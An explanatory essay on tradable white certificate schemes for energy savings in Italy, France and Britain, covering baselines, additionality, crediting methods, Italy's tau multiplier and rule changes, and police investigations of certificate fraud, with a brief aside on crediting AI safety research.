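# Tradable white certificates in Italy, France and Britain, and what they show about crediting AI safety research

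## How a tradable energy-saving obligation works

A white certificate is an official credit for a stated amount of energy saved. Governments create demand for certificates by legally requiring certain energy companies to deliver a quantity of savings by a deadline and accepting certificates as proof. A company can earn certificates by paying for insulation, boilers or better factory equipment, mostly on other people's premises, or buy them from somebody who has done the work. Italy started such a scheme in January 2005, and France followed in 2006. The certificates are called TEE in Italy and CEE in France. Britain set savings targets for its energy suppliers from 2002 but created no certificate that outsiders could earn and sell. Denmark, Poland and the Flemish region of Belgium also had energy efficiency obligations (EEOs) by 2015, according to ENSPOL's *Report on existing and planned EEOs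 in the EU* (2015), a comparison by a group of European energy institutes.

A government could in principle use the same arrangement for other things it wants more of. A law might require AI companies to do a set amount of safety research and let them trade credits for it. Some office would then have to certify that one firm's research is worth as much as another's. Energy is the easier case because savings share a physical unit, and energy-saving schemes have a record of about twenty years.

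### From target to penalty

A government starts with a national target. According to Bertoldi and Rezessy's 2008 review, *Assessment of White Certificate Schemes in Europe*, it can set the target relative to economically possible savings, actual consumption or predicted consumption, and can state it in primary energy, final energy or carbon. Primary energy includes the fuel that a power station burns and partly wastes, while final energy is only what reaches the customer. Italy chose primary energy, measured in tonnes of oil equivalent (toe), each about 11.6 megawatt-hours. Its first phase aimed to save about 3 million toe a year by the fifth year, roughly 1.5% of the country's gross inland consumption.

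The government then divides the target among the obliged parties, the companies that must deliver it, normally by market share. Italy uses each large distributor's share of the electricity or gas delivered nationally two years earlier. Enel Distribuzione, which carried almost 88% of the electricity, therefore received most of the electricity target. Britain divided its target by number of household customers instead. Exempting small firms keeps the list of obliged parties short, but in Italy it left 22% of the obligation unassigned.

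Who ends up paying depends on whether a supplier's share of the obligation changes with its sales. If its target grows with sales, each extra kilowatt-hour requires more certificates, which adds to the cost of selling energy, and the supplier passes that cost on to customers, much like a tax. If the target is a fixed quantity, selling more doesn't raise it, so competition keeps the cost out of the price and the supplier's profit falls. This result comes from an economic model by Quirion, which assumes perfect competition and no state intervention in energy prices. Neither assumption fits these markets well, though the direction of the effect seems sensible.

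Next the regulator decides which measures count. The textbook advice is to admit everything, because the more project costs differ, the more there is to gain from trade. But each new type of project needs its own method of verification, and companies drift towards large projects that are easy to monitor, which tends to leave out housing. Italy opened its scheme to every sector that uses energy. Britain admitted only homes, and at least half of the savings had to come from households on benefits or tax credits. Bertoldi and Rezessy (2006) add in *Tradable Certificates for Energy Savings (White Certificates)* that leaving the choice to the market works only where each credited unit yields the same benefit wherever a company achieves it. If a government values a unit saved in a cold flat more than one saved in a steelworks, but the steelworks saving is cheaper, companies will fund the steelworks.

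An independent body verifies the energy saving from a completed project and issues certificates for it. Each certificate is unique and traceable, with a guarantee that nobody has counted the same saving elsewhere. In Italy and France, parties without an obligation can also hold certificates. Energy service companies (ESCos), which carry out savings projects for a living, can earn certificates and sell them privately or, in Italy, on an exchange. At the deadline, each obliged party hands over enough certificates to match its target, and the authority cancels them so that nobody can use them twice. Italian companies settle every year, while French and British companies settle at the end of a multi-year period. Some schemes let companies bank a surplus for later.

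A company that falls short pays a penalty. France set this at 2 euro cents for each missing kilowatt-hour. The Italian rule was vaguer and required a sanction larger than the investment that would have made up the shortfall. A fixed penalty also caps the price of certificates where paying it cancels the obligation, because no company will pay more for a certificate than the penalty it avoids. In some schemes, companies recover their costs through regulated charges. Italian distributors, for example, get back a sum per certificate from energy bills.

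A government can certify energy savings without letting anyone trade them. It may do so just to check who has complied, or to decide who qualifies for a subsidy.

### The missing half of the measurement

A meter records how much energy a building used. It cannot record how much the building would have used without the new boiler, and a saving is the difference between the two:

saving = baseline − actual use

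The baseline is the energy use against which the regulator counts the saving. The EU's legal definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)558*, involves measuring or estimating consumption before and after an energy-saving measure. Two meter readings alone can't establish the saving, because energy use can also change with output. Suppose a factory used 1,000 megawatt-hours in the year before it replaced its compressors and 900 in the year after. If output stayed level, the saving is plausibly 100 megawatt-hours. If output fell by 6%, and energy use follows output, the factory would have used 940 anyway, so the new compressors saved 40. If output rose by 10%, the baseline is 1,100 and they saved 200.

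A baseline error also causes a larger percentage error in the estimated saving. If the baseline is 1,000 and the true saving is 100, a 5% error in the baseline changes the estimate by 50, or half the true saving. This is common because most efficiency measures cut a building's consumption by only a modest fraction.

A household in a newly insulated home may turn the heating up, so part of the expected saving becomes warmth. Economists call this the rebound effect. Bertoldi and Rezessy cite Milne and Boardman, who found that low-income British households in the late 1990s used about 30% of the potential saving from such improvements for extra comfort. Studies of space heating in Austria found an effect of 20 to 30%. The effect was close to zero for refrigerators, so no single correction fits all measures.

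An emissions cap avoids the need for a baseline. Under the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, the authorities issue a limited number of allowances and each covered plant must hand in one for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Inspectors have to know what the plant emitted. They do not have to know what it would have emitted in some other history. Trade moves allowances between plants, but it cannot increase their number. (Regulators who give allowances away free do often look at past emissions, and a mistake there makes some owners richer than others without changing the total.)

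White certificates belong to the other family of designs, known as baseline-and-credit, which doesn't fix total energy use. A certificate is created whenever an official accepts a claim about what would otherwise have happened, and national energy use can rise even in a year when every obliged party meets its target. In most markets buyers watch for bad goods, but the buyer of a white certificate needs only something the regulator will accept. A generous baseline also makes certificates cheaper for buyers and easier for sellers to produce, so almost all of the scrutiny has to come from the regulator.

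The European Union's energy-saving target shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), the EU's current law on energy efficiency, gives the target in its recitals as a cut of 11.7% in 2030 compared with a projection made in 2020. Compared with the older projection of 2007, the same effort is a cut of 38% in final energy consumption. The recitals also give the target as a quantity, 763 million tonnes of oil equivalent of final consumption in 2030. Statisticians can check that figure against national energy accounts without using either projection, but no such check exists for a single certificate.

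### Additionality and the EU directive

The directive also requires each member state to save energy. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/1590* (2024) explains how to calculate the amount. Each year, a state must add new savings equal to at least a set percentage of its average yearly final consumption from 2016 to 2018. The minimum is 0.8% for 2021 to 2023, 1.3% for 2024 and 2025, 1.5% for 2026 and 2027, and 1.9% for 2028 to 2030. (Cyprus and Malta have lower rates.) Savings from a lasting measure count again every year until 2030, so work done in 2021 counts ten times and work done in 2030 counts once. Over the decade, the required savings add up to about 63% of a single year's consumption, ignoring a change in the definition of consumption from 2024. The Commission also calls the 2016–2018 average a baseline, but it is used only to set how much a state must save,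 not to judge whether a given boiler saved energy.

States may meet the duty through an obligation on energy companies, through other policies such as taxes and subsidies, or through both. They had until 11 October 2025 to write the new rules into national law. The directive does not require them to allow trade, but that may change, as the European Commission has said it will explore white certificates and auctions to reward savings. It has scheduled its proposal for the rules after 2030 for the last quarter of 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

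Annex V of the directive, in the text from the Council of the European Union, sets the additionality test that any such scheme must apply. A saving counts only if it would not have happened had the obliged parties and the public authorities in charge done nothing. To judge this, a state must consider at least the trend in energy consumption, changes in consumer behaviour, technical progress and the effect of other policies. Savings that follow from mandatory EU law generally do not count, because somebody would have had to make them anyway, though the annex makes an exception for the renovation of existing buildings. A scheme that persuades a household to replace an old appliance early may claim full credit, but only up to the date when the average appliance of that kind would have reached the end of its life.

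These rules replace a question about one household, which regulators can't answer, with one about averages and dates. National regulators have used similar substitutes. When an organisation without an obligation applied for certificates under the first French rules, officials checked whether the project raised the organisation's turnover. If it did, they certified only innovative products, meaning those at least 20% more efficient than standard equipment and with a market share below 5%. The reasoning seems to be that firms don't need a reward for selling products that already sell well. Such a test is workable, but it will reject some projects that needed the help and accept some that didn't.

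Italy's early record shows that a scheme can fall short on additionality even when everyone follows the rules. The scheme was due to begin in 2002 but became operational only in 2005, and the regulator had to certify many projects from the years between. Bertoldi and Rezessy report that these early projects made up the largest part of all certified savings by mid-2007, which in their view undermined the scheme's effectiveness. Some of the companies may have acted because they expected certificates (the decrees dated from 2001), so it would be wrong to discount all of these savings, but nobody can say how much to discount.

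### Four ways of counting

Annex V names four general methods for calculating a saving, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

A deemed saving comes from a fixed table. The regulator uses results from earlier, independently monitored installations of the same kind to work out a typical saving per square metre of insulation or per boiler, and credits that amount each time. The applicant has to show little more than that the installation took place. The method is cheap and suits small standard measures in thousands of homes, where measuring each home's saving could cost more than the energy is worth. The credited amount reflects an average building and average workmanship, so it can be wrong for any one home. Overestimates and underestimates may cancel out over many homes, but only if those homes resemble the ones that were monitored.

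A metered saving is the recorded fall in energy use, corrected for weather, occupancy, production levels and additionality. Somebody has to install meters, collect data from before the project, build a model of the site and defend it to the regulator. Italy's early minimum project sizes give an idea of the burden. An obliged company could apply with savings of 25 toe a year under the deemed method, but needed 100 toe for an engineering estimate and 200 toe for a metering plan. Metering reveals faulty work and equipment that nobody switches on. Like the deemed method's table, it does not observe the baseline, and where the saving is small compared with the normal variation in a site's consumption, the corrections can be larger than the saving itself.

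Scaled savings are engineering estimates. The annex allows them where solid measurements would be difficult or disproportionately expensive, for example when a motor has a different power rating from the one originally tested. It also allows them where qualified experts, independent of the companies involved, apply an established national method. The main cost is the expert's time. Even when the physics is right, the estimate can be wrong because it assumes the wrong number of running hours for the machine.

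Surveyed savings cover changes in behaviour after advice, labelling or an information campaign, and the annex does not allow them for physical installations. A survey costs little for each person it reaches, but people may misremember what they did, or credit the campaign with something they had already planned. The Flemish scheme avoided this problem by requiring distributors to run information campaigns but giving them no savings credit for it.

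The annex also lets a state estimate savings for poor and vulnerable households as if they heated their homes to a standard level of comfort. A family that could not afford to heat its flat uses little energy before the insulation and perhaps no less after it, so a meter would show almost no saving. Crediting a saving anyway is a defensible social choice, but it means the certified figure can, by design, exceed the fall in consumption.

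### Paying for the act or for the result

Under deemed crediting, a company's income from a job is the figure in the table multiplied by the price of a certificate, regardless of how much energy the building goes on to use. A low-energy lamp earns the same credit whether it is used in a kitchen or left in a drawer. In this sense the method rewards effort rather than outcome, and it rewards effort only loosely, because the credit depends on a documented installation. A careful installer earns the same as a careless one, who has lower costs.

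The table can also be wrong because companies choose which sites to work on. Suppose it credits 10 units for insulating a wall, the true saving ranges from 4 to 16, and the walls that save 4 are the easiest to reach. Companies looking for cheap jobs will insulate those walls, and the average of 10, correct when the regulator calculated it, will become an overestimate even if nobody is dishonest. Regulators can respond with inspections, quality standards and regular revision of the tables, but they still issue credits before they know the result. France issued certificates after a programme was in place but before the savings had occurred, and Italy for some years used a multiplier to credit savings expected after the crediting period had ended.

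A regulator could withhold credit until meters showed the savings. The companies would then bear the risk of cold winters, factory closures and tenants opening windows, and they would charge for that risk or avoid small projects. For loft insulation in ordinary houses, deemed crediting is probably the right choice, provided that somebody keeps checking the table of deemed savings against real consumption.

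### A worked trade

In a simple example, two companies must each deliver 100 units of energy savings. The first can produce a unit for 20 euros and the second for 50, so without trade they spend 2,000 and 5,000 euros, or 7,000 in total. If the first company produces all 200 units and sells half of them to the second, the total cost falls to 4,000 euros, a saving of 3,000. At a price of 35 euros per unit, the companies share that saving equally, because the seller makes 15 euros on each unit it sells and the buyer saves 15 euros on each unit it buys. In practice, costs rise as the easy projects run out, so one company would seldom produce everything, but trade still lowers the total cost by shifting production to the company that can do it for less.

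Now suppose that a third of the first company's units are not additional.

| Case | Certificates | Total cost (euros) | Real savings (units) | Cost per real unit (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade, all units additional | 200 | 7,000 | 200 | 35 |
| Trade, all units additional | 200 | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
| No trade, a third of the first company's units not additional | 200 | 7,000 | 167 | 42 |
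| Trade, a third of the first company's units not additional | 200 | 4,000 | 133 | 30 |

The register shows 200 certificates in every row. With the flawed units, trade still saves 3,000 euros, but it also removes 33 units of real savings, because it moves work to a company whose units are not all additional. Trade is still worthwhile, because a real unit from that company costs 30 euros, compared with 50 from the other. A regulator who knew about the problem could demand 300 certificates instead of 200 and get the full 200 units of real savings for 6,000 euros. The first company remains the cheaper source until 60% of its units are not additional, but the regulator does not know the actual fraction.

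The problem is worse if units are cheap for the same reason that they are poor quality. A homeowner who has already decided to insulate the loft will sign over the credit for a small payment, so units that are not additional are often the cheapest to collect. Suppose a real saving costs either company 50 euros a unit, but the first has found enough such homeowners to supply 200 units at 5 euros each. With trade, the second company buys 100 of those units from the first to meet its obligation. Together they spend 1,000 euros and hold 200 valid certificates, but have caused no additional energy saving. Without trade, the second company would have had to find its own 100 units, and might have produced real savings.

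### Who owes and who may trade

Italy places the obligation on distributors, which run the local wires and pipes, while France and Britain place it on suppliers, which sell the energy. Britain had no open certificate market. Suppliers could transfer obligations or completed measures to each other, but only after meeting their own targets, and no one else could earn savings that counted toward the targets. The table gives the early rules as Bertoldi and Rezessy described them in 2008, and its British row covers the phase from 2005 to 2008.

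| Country | Obliged party | Unit | Who may trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Electricity and gas distributors with more than 100,000 customers | One toe of primary energy | Distributors, their subsidiaries and ESCos, privately or on an exchange |
| France | Suppliers of electricity, gas, heating, cooling and domestic fuel above a sales threshold | kWh cumac: final energy saved over a measure's life, with later years discounted | Obliged suppliers and any other organisation with enough certified savings, by private deal only |
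| Britain | Electricity and gas suppliers with at least 50,000 household customers | Kilowatt-hours saved over a measure's life, discounted and weighted by the carbon content of the fuel | Obliged suppliers only, among themselves and without certificates |

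## Italy: how projects were turned into certificates

Italy placed its savings obligation on distributors through two laws, one for electricity in 1999 and one for gas in 2000. The size threshold for obliged distributors was at first 100,000 customers and is now 50,000. For 2025 the regulator identified 46 obliged companies, most with small targets. E-Distribuzione, formerly Enel Distribuzione, owes 83% of that year's electricity certificates and Italgas Reti owes 48% of the gas certificates, according to GSE's *Rapporto annuale certificati bianchi 2025*.

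### Who runs the scheme and who sells

Four public bodies share the work. The energy ministry sets the yearly obligations and writes the guidelines on what counts as a saving. ARERA, the energy regulator, works out each distributor's share, decides how much distributors recover from energy bills and fines those that fall short. The GSE, a state company, assesses projects and certifies their savings, which the regulator did until 2013. The GME, the state company that runs Italy's power exchange, issues the certificates and operates the market for them. In *I fallimenti della regolazione* (2018), Goldoni, who teaches at the University of Verona, argues that this division of work made it hard to coordinate rule changes or to react quickly to problems in the market. He adds that an application took about a year and a half to assess, even in the best case.

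Distributors must hand over their certificates by 31 May of the following year. They may deliver as little as 60% of the year's obligation on time if they make up the rest within two years. They buy nearly all the certificates they need. In 2025 their own projects earned less than 2% of the certificates the GSE recognised for efficiency work.

For most of the scheme's life the typical seller has been an ESCo. It finds a site, prepares the application, receives the certificates and sells them, then passes almost all of the money to the site's owner and keeps a few per cent. *White certificates as a tool to promote energy efficiency in industry* (Di Santo, Biele and Forni, 2016) reports that ESCos filed 96% of the proposals in 2015 and accounted for 70% of the savings. Di Santo, Biele and Forni all work for FIRE, an Italian federation that promotes efficient energy use. They also report that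 if the owner closes or alters the plant, the GSE asks the ESCo to return money, most of which it has already passed on, and that many small ESCos had not written contracts to cover this.

### Three ways to claim a saving

Until 2017, applicants could choose among three methods. Under the standardised method, they claimed deemed savings from the technical sheet that the authorities published for each type of measure, and they received new certificates every three months.

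The analytical method also used a published sheet, but this one contained a formula that the applicant had to fill in with meter readings. For a central boiler in an office building, the readings were the heat produced and the fuel and electricity used. Goldoni groups this method with the standardised one because the authorities wrote the sheets for both in advance, whereas Di Santo and colleagues count its savings as measured. Both descriptions are fair, because the meter recorded actual use and the sheet supplied the baseline.

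Under the metered method, the applicant designed the whole calculation, proposing a baseline, a case for additionality, a set of meters and a formula. It could claim certificates only after the authorities had approved the plan, and then sent in readings once or twice a year. The method left a lot to the judgement of officials, who sometimes accepted baselines based on too little data.

| Method | Source of the baseline | What the applicant measured |
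|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Published sheet | Nothing beyond the number of units installed |
| Analytical | Published sheet | Energy use and output, as the sheet required |
| Metered | Applicant's own plan, approved in advance | Everything that the plan listed |

The standardised method supplied about 90% of savings in 2007. Its most successful sheet was the one for compact fluorescent lamps in homes, because lamps are cheap and a company can hand out thousands of them without visiting any homes. Projects from before 2005 also added certificates to the market. Distributors needed only a fixed number, so supply exceeded demand and prices stayed low for years.

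One would also expect low prices if many of these savings were not additional. Goldoni cites Moser, who found that obligation schemes tend to begin with measures that customers would have taken anyway. This was probably true of lamps too, though Goldoni gives no figure for how many households would have bought them unaided.

Some sheets offered too many certificates and others too few. One for uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep computers running in a blackout, was so generous that some traders gave away low-quality units just to collect the certificates, and the ministry withdrew it. The sheets for home heat pumps and natural gas cars attracted few applicants because the paperwork cost too much compared with the certificates on offer. Goldoni would still have kept the method and corrected the faulty sheets, because the method cost so little to run.

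### The tau coefficient

Most projects earned certificates for only five years, however long the equipment lasted. A furnace with a 20-year working life earned them for a quarter of that time. In late 2011, with obligations rising, the regulator introduced a multiplier called tau, which gave projects certificates for later years' savings within the crediting period.

To derive it, take a project that saves one toe in its first year. Suppose that the saving shrinks by a fraction d each year as the equipment ages, so that after i years it is (1 − d)^i. Let U be the crediting period and T the technical life, both in years. The years without credit run from i = U to i = T − 1. Adding up their savings, spreading the total evenly over the U crediting years and adding the one certificate already due gives:

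tau = 1 + [sum from i = U to T − 1 of (1 − d)^i] / U

For industrial equipment with U = 5, T = 20 and d = 2%, the sum is a geometric series:

(0.98^5 − 0.98^20) / 0.02 = (0.9039 − 0.6676) / 0.02 ≈ 11.82

Dividing by 5 gives 2.36, so tau is 3.36. Goldoni quotes the same value from the economist Stede as typical for industry.

The table applies this to a project that saves 1,000 toe a year. Like the formula, it ignores any decline during the first five years.

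| Period | Energy saved (toe) | Certificates without tau | Certificates with tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 16,816 |
| Years 6 to 20 | 11,816 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole life | 16,816 | 5,000 | 16,816 |

Over the machine's whole life, the certificates issued with tau match the energy saved. Under the old rule, almost 12,000 toe of savings had in effect earned no certificates. But tau meant issuing certificates based on a forecast that the machine would run for 20 years and the factory would stay open. When a plant closed early, the GSE had to ask for money back, which is one reason the ministry later dropped the coefficient.

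Tau also meant that the number of certificates no longer measured how much energy the scheme saved that year. The average tau in 2015 was 2.9, so only about one in three certificates stood for energy saved that year. By the end of 2015 the scheme had issued 36 million certificates for 22 million toe of savings. Yearly savings had been falling since 2012, while the number of certificates kept rising until 2014. Recorded savings fell partly because a project drops out of the count after its five years, even if it goes on saving energy. Even so, a distributor could meet a rising obligation with shrinking certified savings.

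It is doubtful that the tau multiplier brought in extra projects. At a constant certificate price, it nearly tripled the cost of each toe saved during the crediting period. Di Santo and colleagues would accept that cost if tau had led to more projects, but they found that new metered proposals had started rising in 2009 or 2010 and did not rise faster after 2011.

Applications of all kinds jumped from 4,626 in 2012 to 21,708 in 2013, but the GSE attributes this to a deadline. From the middle of 2013, applicants could no longer combine certificates with other state incentives, and from January 2014 the scheme admitted only new projects. The 7.5 million certificates issued in 2014, a record, went mainly to work that companies had already completed.

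### The move to industry

Homes and services supplied most of the early savings. By 2015 industry supplied about 62%, and applicants measured about 85% of all savings. The shift to industry was partly due to tau, which gave industrial equipment a high multiplier because of its long technical life. The authorities had also made the standardised sheets harder to use, and factories had needed several years to learn how to document a baseline.

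FIRE had predicted the shift in 2003, before trading began. It argued that industrial projects pay for themselves quickly, so five years of certificates are worth a lot compared with the original investment. Insulating a house takes much longer to pay off, and the same certificates cover a smaller share of the cost.

The shift improved the measurement of energy use but probably made additionality worse. Goldoni points out that companies are better than households at finding profitable savings for themselves, so incentives add less. In support he mentions a Bank of Italy study in which three quarters of the firms interviewed said they invested in energy efficiency even without incentives. He takes the figure from a 2012 report by the research firm RIE and does not give the sample size or the wording of the question.

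The interviews behind that result took place in 2012 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how firms behaved when tau was in full use. They also concern what firms do in general. A company that replaces its motors without help may still need certificates to justify rebuilding a furnace, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of industrial certificates lacked additionality. A 2017 market analysis by Galileia, which Goldoni also quotes, described certificates as speeding up industrial investments without being necessary for them. If that is right, a project brought forward by two years should earn two years of credit, and five years of certificates multiplied by tau would be far too many.

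The GSE tried to deal with the problem by asking applicants what their projects cost and how quickly they would recover the money. It treated a short payback time as a sign that the company would have invested anyway. The test was sensible, but the 2012 guidelines did not provide for it, and the GSE never published its cutoff. Companies could not tell in advance whether two years or three would count as too short, and many went to court.

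### The baseline rules of 2017 and 2018

A decree of January 2017 abolished tau for new projects. It partly offset this with longer crediting periods and a smaller multiplier, k, which moved some certificates into the first half of the period. It also made the baseline stricter and closed the standard form, which had been used for lamps and for false applications.

Under the new rule, the GSE set the baseline at the plant's previous energy use or that of a standard new plant, whichever was lower. Goldoni gives two examples, using figures from a 2017 presentation by Rotiroti. In the first, a plant used 100 units before the project and 70 after it, while a standard new plant would use 85. The plant earns credit for only 15 of the 30 units saved, because ordinary replacement would have saved the other 15. In the second, a plant used 90 units before the project and 70 after it, while a standard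 new plant would use 100. This plant earns credit for all 20 units saved.

Goldoni objects that the rule penalises companies that acted early. A plant that had stayed at the standard level of 100 would have earned 30 for reaching the same 70. This is true, but the efficient plant saved only 20, and crediting it with 30 would have paid for an improvement it had made without the scheme. The more serious problem is that a company that expects to apply for certificates has a reason to put off smaller improvements until then.

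Confindustria, the main employers' federation, suspected that the GSE had based the standard figure on the best plants in each sector instead of typical ones. In 2017 the average metered project approved under the new guidelines was expected to save 277 toe, compared with 3,340 under the old ones. The new figure covers only the first months of the rules, so the gap may partly reflect which companies applied first.

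In May 2018 another decree changed the calculation for replacement projects. The saving became the difference between energy use before and after the replacement, regardless of what a standard plant would have used, but the crediting period became shorter than for new installations.

| Case | Use before | Standard plant | Use after | Yearly credit, 2017 rule | Yearly credit, 2018 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
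| Old plant | 100 | 85 | 70 | 15 | 30 |
| Efficient plant | 90 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 20 |

The old plant gains from the change as long as it keeps more than half of its previous crediting period. The efficient plant loses because it earns the same each year for fewer years. The EU's time limit on credit for early replacement has a similar logic. The 2018 decree also added 30 types of project for which applicants could use ready-made sheets. It introduced virtual certificates too, which distributors can buy from the GSE to ease a shortage but which represent no energy saving.

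### The 2025 decree and current volumes

The current rules come from the Ministero dell'Ambiente e della Sicurezza Energetica's *Decreto 21 luglio 2025* (2025), in force since 12 September 2025. It sets these obligations, in millions of certificates:

| 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 | 1.68 | 1.98 | 2.28 | 2.58 | 2.89 |

The obligation more than doubles in five years, but it starts low and will not pass its 2024 level of 2.42 million until 2029.

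The decree keeps previous energy use as the normal baseline and uses the market standard for new plants, which have no previous use. It offers a metered method and a method still called "standardised", which now requires measurements on a representative sample of sites. Applicants may use the standardised method for similar projects at many sites where metering each one would be too expensive or impractical. Work must normally start after the application, which rules out the kind of retrospective claim that filled the register in 2014.

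Several changes should make the scheme easier to use. Applicants under either method can file a simplified request to certify their savings, although the GSE was still updating its guide to the rules when it published its report for 2025. Different owners can combine small projects of the same type into one application if the total saving is no more than 50 toe a year. The GSE has 90 days to assess a project, plus 60 more if it asks for more information. The ministry may also introduce auctions in which companies would bid for a fixed payment per toe saved, which would protect them from changes in the certificate price.

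In 2025 the GSE recognised 787,629 certificates for efficiency projects, 3% more than in 2024, against savings of 433,439 toe.

| Rules and method | Certificates | Savings (toe) | Certificates per toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2017, metered | 438,643 | 118,636 | 3.7 |
| Before 2017, analytical | 11,021 | 3,979 | 2.8 |
| Before 2017, standardised | 42,718 | 15,577 | 2.7 |
| Since 2017, metered | 289,855 | 289,855 | 1.0 |
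| Since 2017, standardised by sample | 5,392 | 5,392 | 1.0 |
| Total | 787,629 | 433,439 | 1.8 |

Eight years after the ministry abolished tau for new projects, older ones still produced most of the certificates but less than a third of the savings. The ratio of 1.0 for newer projects is approximate, because the GSE did not adjust their savings for the multiplier k or for the certificates it halves when a company also receives certain other state aid. Industry, which used to earn the most certificates, earned about 39% of them in 2025, while networks, services and transport together earned 51%. Street lighting made up most of the new proposals in that group.

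The largest source of certificates is now cogeneration, which produces electricity and useful heat in one plant and has its own crediting rules. In 2025 the GSE recognised 1.70 million certificates for it, bought back 0.62 million at a set price and left 1.08 million for the owners to sell. For the 2025 obligation year, which ends in May 2026, the GSE expected a supply of 2.26 million certificates from all sources, including those already in accounts. Distributors needed 1.65 million to meet the legal minimum and about 3.10 million to meet their full obligation, which included amounts still owed from 2023 and 2024. The expected supply was therefore enough for them to comply on time but not to clear the backlog.

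## Italy: fraud with standard-form certificates

An ESCo that used the standard form earned certificates by declaring what it had installed and where. It did not have to show that any building was using less energy. Di Santo and colleagues list a higher risk of fraud among the drawbacks of such simplified methods, along with rough estimates and savings that may not last. Italian investigators say that from 2014 some companies used the form to collect tens of millions of euros for work that nobody had done.

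### How a shell company earned certificates

The fullest account of the method comes from Carta bianca, an investigation that began in the Aosta Valley and led to arrests in November 2021. Gazzetta Matin's *Maxi truffa sull’energetico, così i “certificati bianchi” si trasformavano in milioni* draws on the police statement and the judge's arrest order. It gives the investigators' version of events, from before any trial.

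The group first needed companies that the GSE recognised as ESCos. Investigators counted eight, registered in different provinces of northern Italy but all run from one office in Turin. The companies had no employees or equipment, only a figurehead as director. Officers found an empty, disused warehouse at the registered address of one, in Saint-Christophe near Aosta.

The group then searched the web for real buildings, and for real firms and people to name as the owners who had benefited. It declared that an ESCo had replaced the boilers or insulated the walls in these buildings. Real addresses presumably helped, because an official who looked one up would find a building. Companies registered with the GSE, filed projects and received decisions entirely online, and the judge noted that nobody checked anything on site. The eight companies filed 95 of these projects.

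The GSE recognised certificates for the declared savings, and the companies sold them. Investigators put the total at about 27 million euros, or roughly 284,000 euros per project. The company with the empty warehouse had filed 26 projects in the first half of 2016. By 2020 it had received more than 8 million euros from the GME, which runs the exchange.

The companies immediately paid the money to other Italian and foreign firms against false invoices, through accounts in eleven countries, including Albania and the United Kingdom. Couriers brought it back to Italy as cash, and the group allegedly spent it on cryptocurrency, financial products and luxury property, including villas on the islands of Ischia and Ventotene. Investigators believe the group laundered at least 14 million euros this way.

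### Why nobody complained

The supposed customers in this fraud had paid nothing and didn't know that the projects existed, so they had no reason to complain. Officers tried to contact the people and firms named in the Saint-Christophe company's 26 projects. Some did not exist, and the others said that they had never dealt with the company.

The distributor that bought the certificates had no reason to complain either. It needed certificates that the GSE would accept, and these were genuine, though the proper authority had issued them for a false claim. For each certificate, the distributor also recovered a sum from energy bills, which the regulator linked to the market price. If it had paid investigators to visit boiler rooms, it would have spent its own money to protect the people who pay those bills.

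Everyone who paid an energy bill bore the cost of the fraud. Each lost a small amount through the line for system charges and could not tell how much of that charge had paid for boilers that did not exist. After the arrests, the consumer association Codacons announced a collective action on their behalf.

Honest ESCos had a reason to object, since false certificates compete with real ones and push down the price. But a rival could hardly report a file without knowing which building it covered. So the GSE, which had approved the files, was left to detect the fraud.

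### Four investigations

The first large case came to light in the summer of 2017. Di Santo and colleagues credit its discovery to both the GSE's checks and the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police. The 700 million euros reported in headlines was the provisional value of the certificates involved. The companies had obtained only 105 million of this, which they moved to Eastern Europe and the United Arab Emirates through a chain of linked firms.

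A second investigation, by the Guardia di Finanza of Treviso in 2019, examined the declarations of 15 ESCos in cities from Turin to Catanzaro. According to FIRSTonline, an Italian business news site, police reported 28 people to prosecutors for aggravated fraud and arrested seven of them. The authorities ordered the seizure of assets worth up to 110 million euros, but police had seized about 6 million when the article appeared. According to the article, the companies might have made over 500 million euros in profits in later years if nobody had caught them.

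The Turin investigation, Bianco Sporco ("dirty white"), began in 2018 and concerned events from 2014 to 2021. Investigators built the case with the help of suspicious transaction reports, phone taps and financial records. They examined more than 1,000 projects and judged 508 fictitious. The judge sent 13 people to prison, put three under house arrest and ordered six to report daily to the police, though the headline of Cuneodice's *Truffa sui certificati energetici, 22 arresti in tutta Italia* counts all 22 as arrests. Investigators estimated the profit at about 30 million euros and said the group had laundered more than 13 million, partly by withdrawing cash and buying gold. The police also stated that the suspects are innocent until a court finds otherwise.

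Some of the Turin files gave land-registry details that did not exist or had no connection with the named beneficiary. Checking the details against the land register would have exposed those files without visiting any building.

The Aosta case also moved to Turin, because the judge in Aosta ruled that he lacked jurisdiction. It began in summer 2019, when German authorities checking a company in Germany asked the Aosta police about the firm at Saint-Christophe. Of the 113 suspects, Italian police later arrested 17 and police in Duisburg arrested five. The charges were criminal association, aggravated fraud and money laundering. Police seized assets worth about 41 million euros, which equals the 27 million of alleged proceeds plus the 14 million allegedly laundered.

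Adding up the four cases would be a mistake, because the totals for 2017 and Treviso include money that nobody had received, and a seizure order freezes assets during a case without settling who is guilty. All the figures come from investigators before trial. They are good evidence of how the method worked, because separate police forces described much the same steps, but weaker evidence of how much money was lost.

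Di Santo and colleagues blame high certificate prices for attracting criminals. High prices probably made the fraud more profitable, but the alleged offences in the Turin case began in 2014, before prices rose sharply between 2016 and 2018. A false file costs so little to produce that the fraud would be profitable at almost any certificate price.

### What the GSE found when it looked

The GSE began checking standard forms on a large scale in 2017. GSE's *Rapporto Annuale Certificati Bianchi 2017* (2021) gives this breakdown of the year's checks:

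| Method and type of check | Files | Certificates per year | Value per year (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form, on paper | 2,886 | 410,758 | 73.5 |
| Standard form, with site visit | 7 | 3,382 | 0.6 |
| Other methods, on paper | 31 | 7,659 | 1.4 |
| Other methods, with site visit | 30 | 235,762 | 42.2 |
| Total | 2,954 | 657,561 | 117.7 |

The GSE completed 1,539 checks that year. It found nothing wrong in 43 and ruled against the applicant in the other 1,496, or 97%. It calculated that it should recover about 99.5 million euros from those applicants and that stopping their files had avoided another 221 million in future payments.

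FIRSTonline reports that the GSE completed 10,600 checks on standard forms from 2017 to 2019 and cancelled over 10,000 files, worth 600 million euros. The article describes the cancelled files as, in practice, fake declarations of savings that nobody had achieved.

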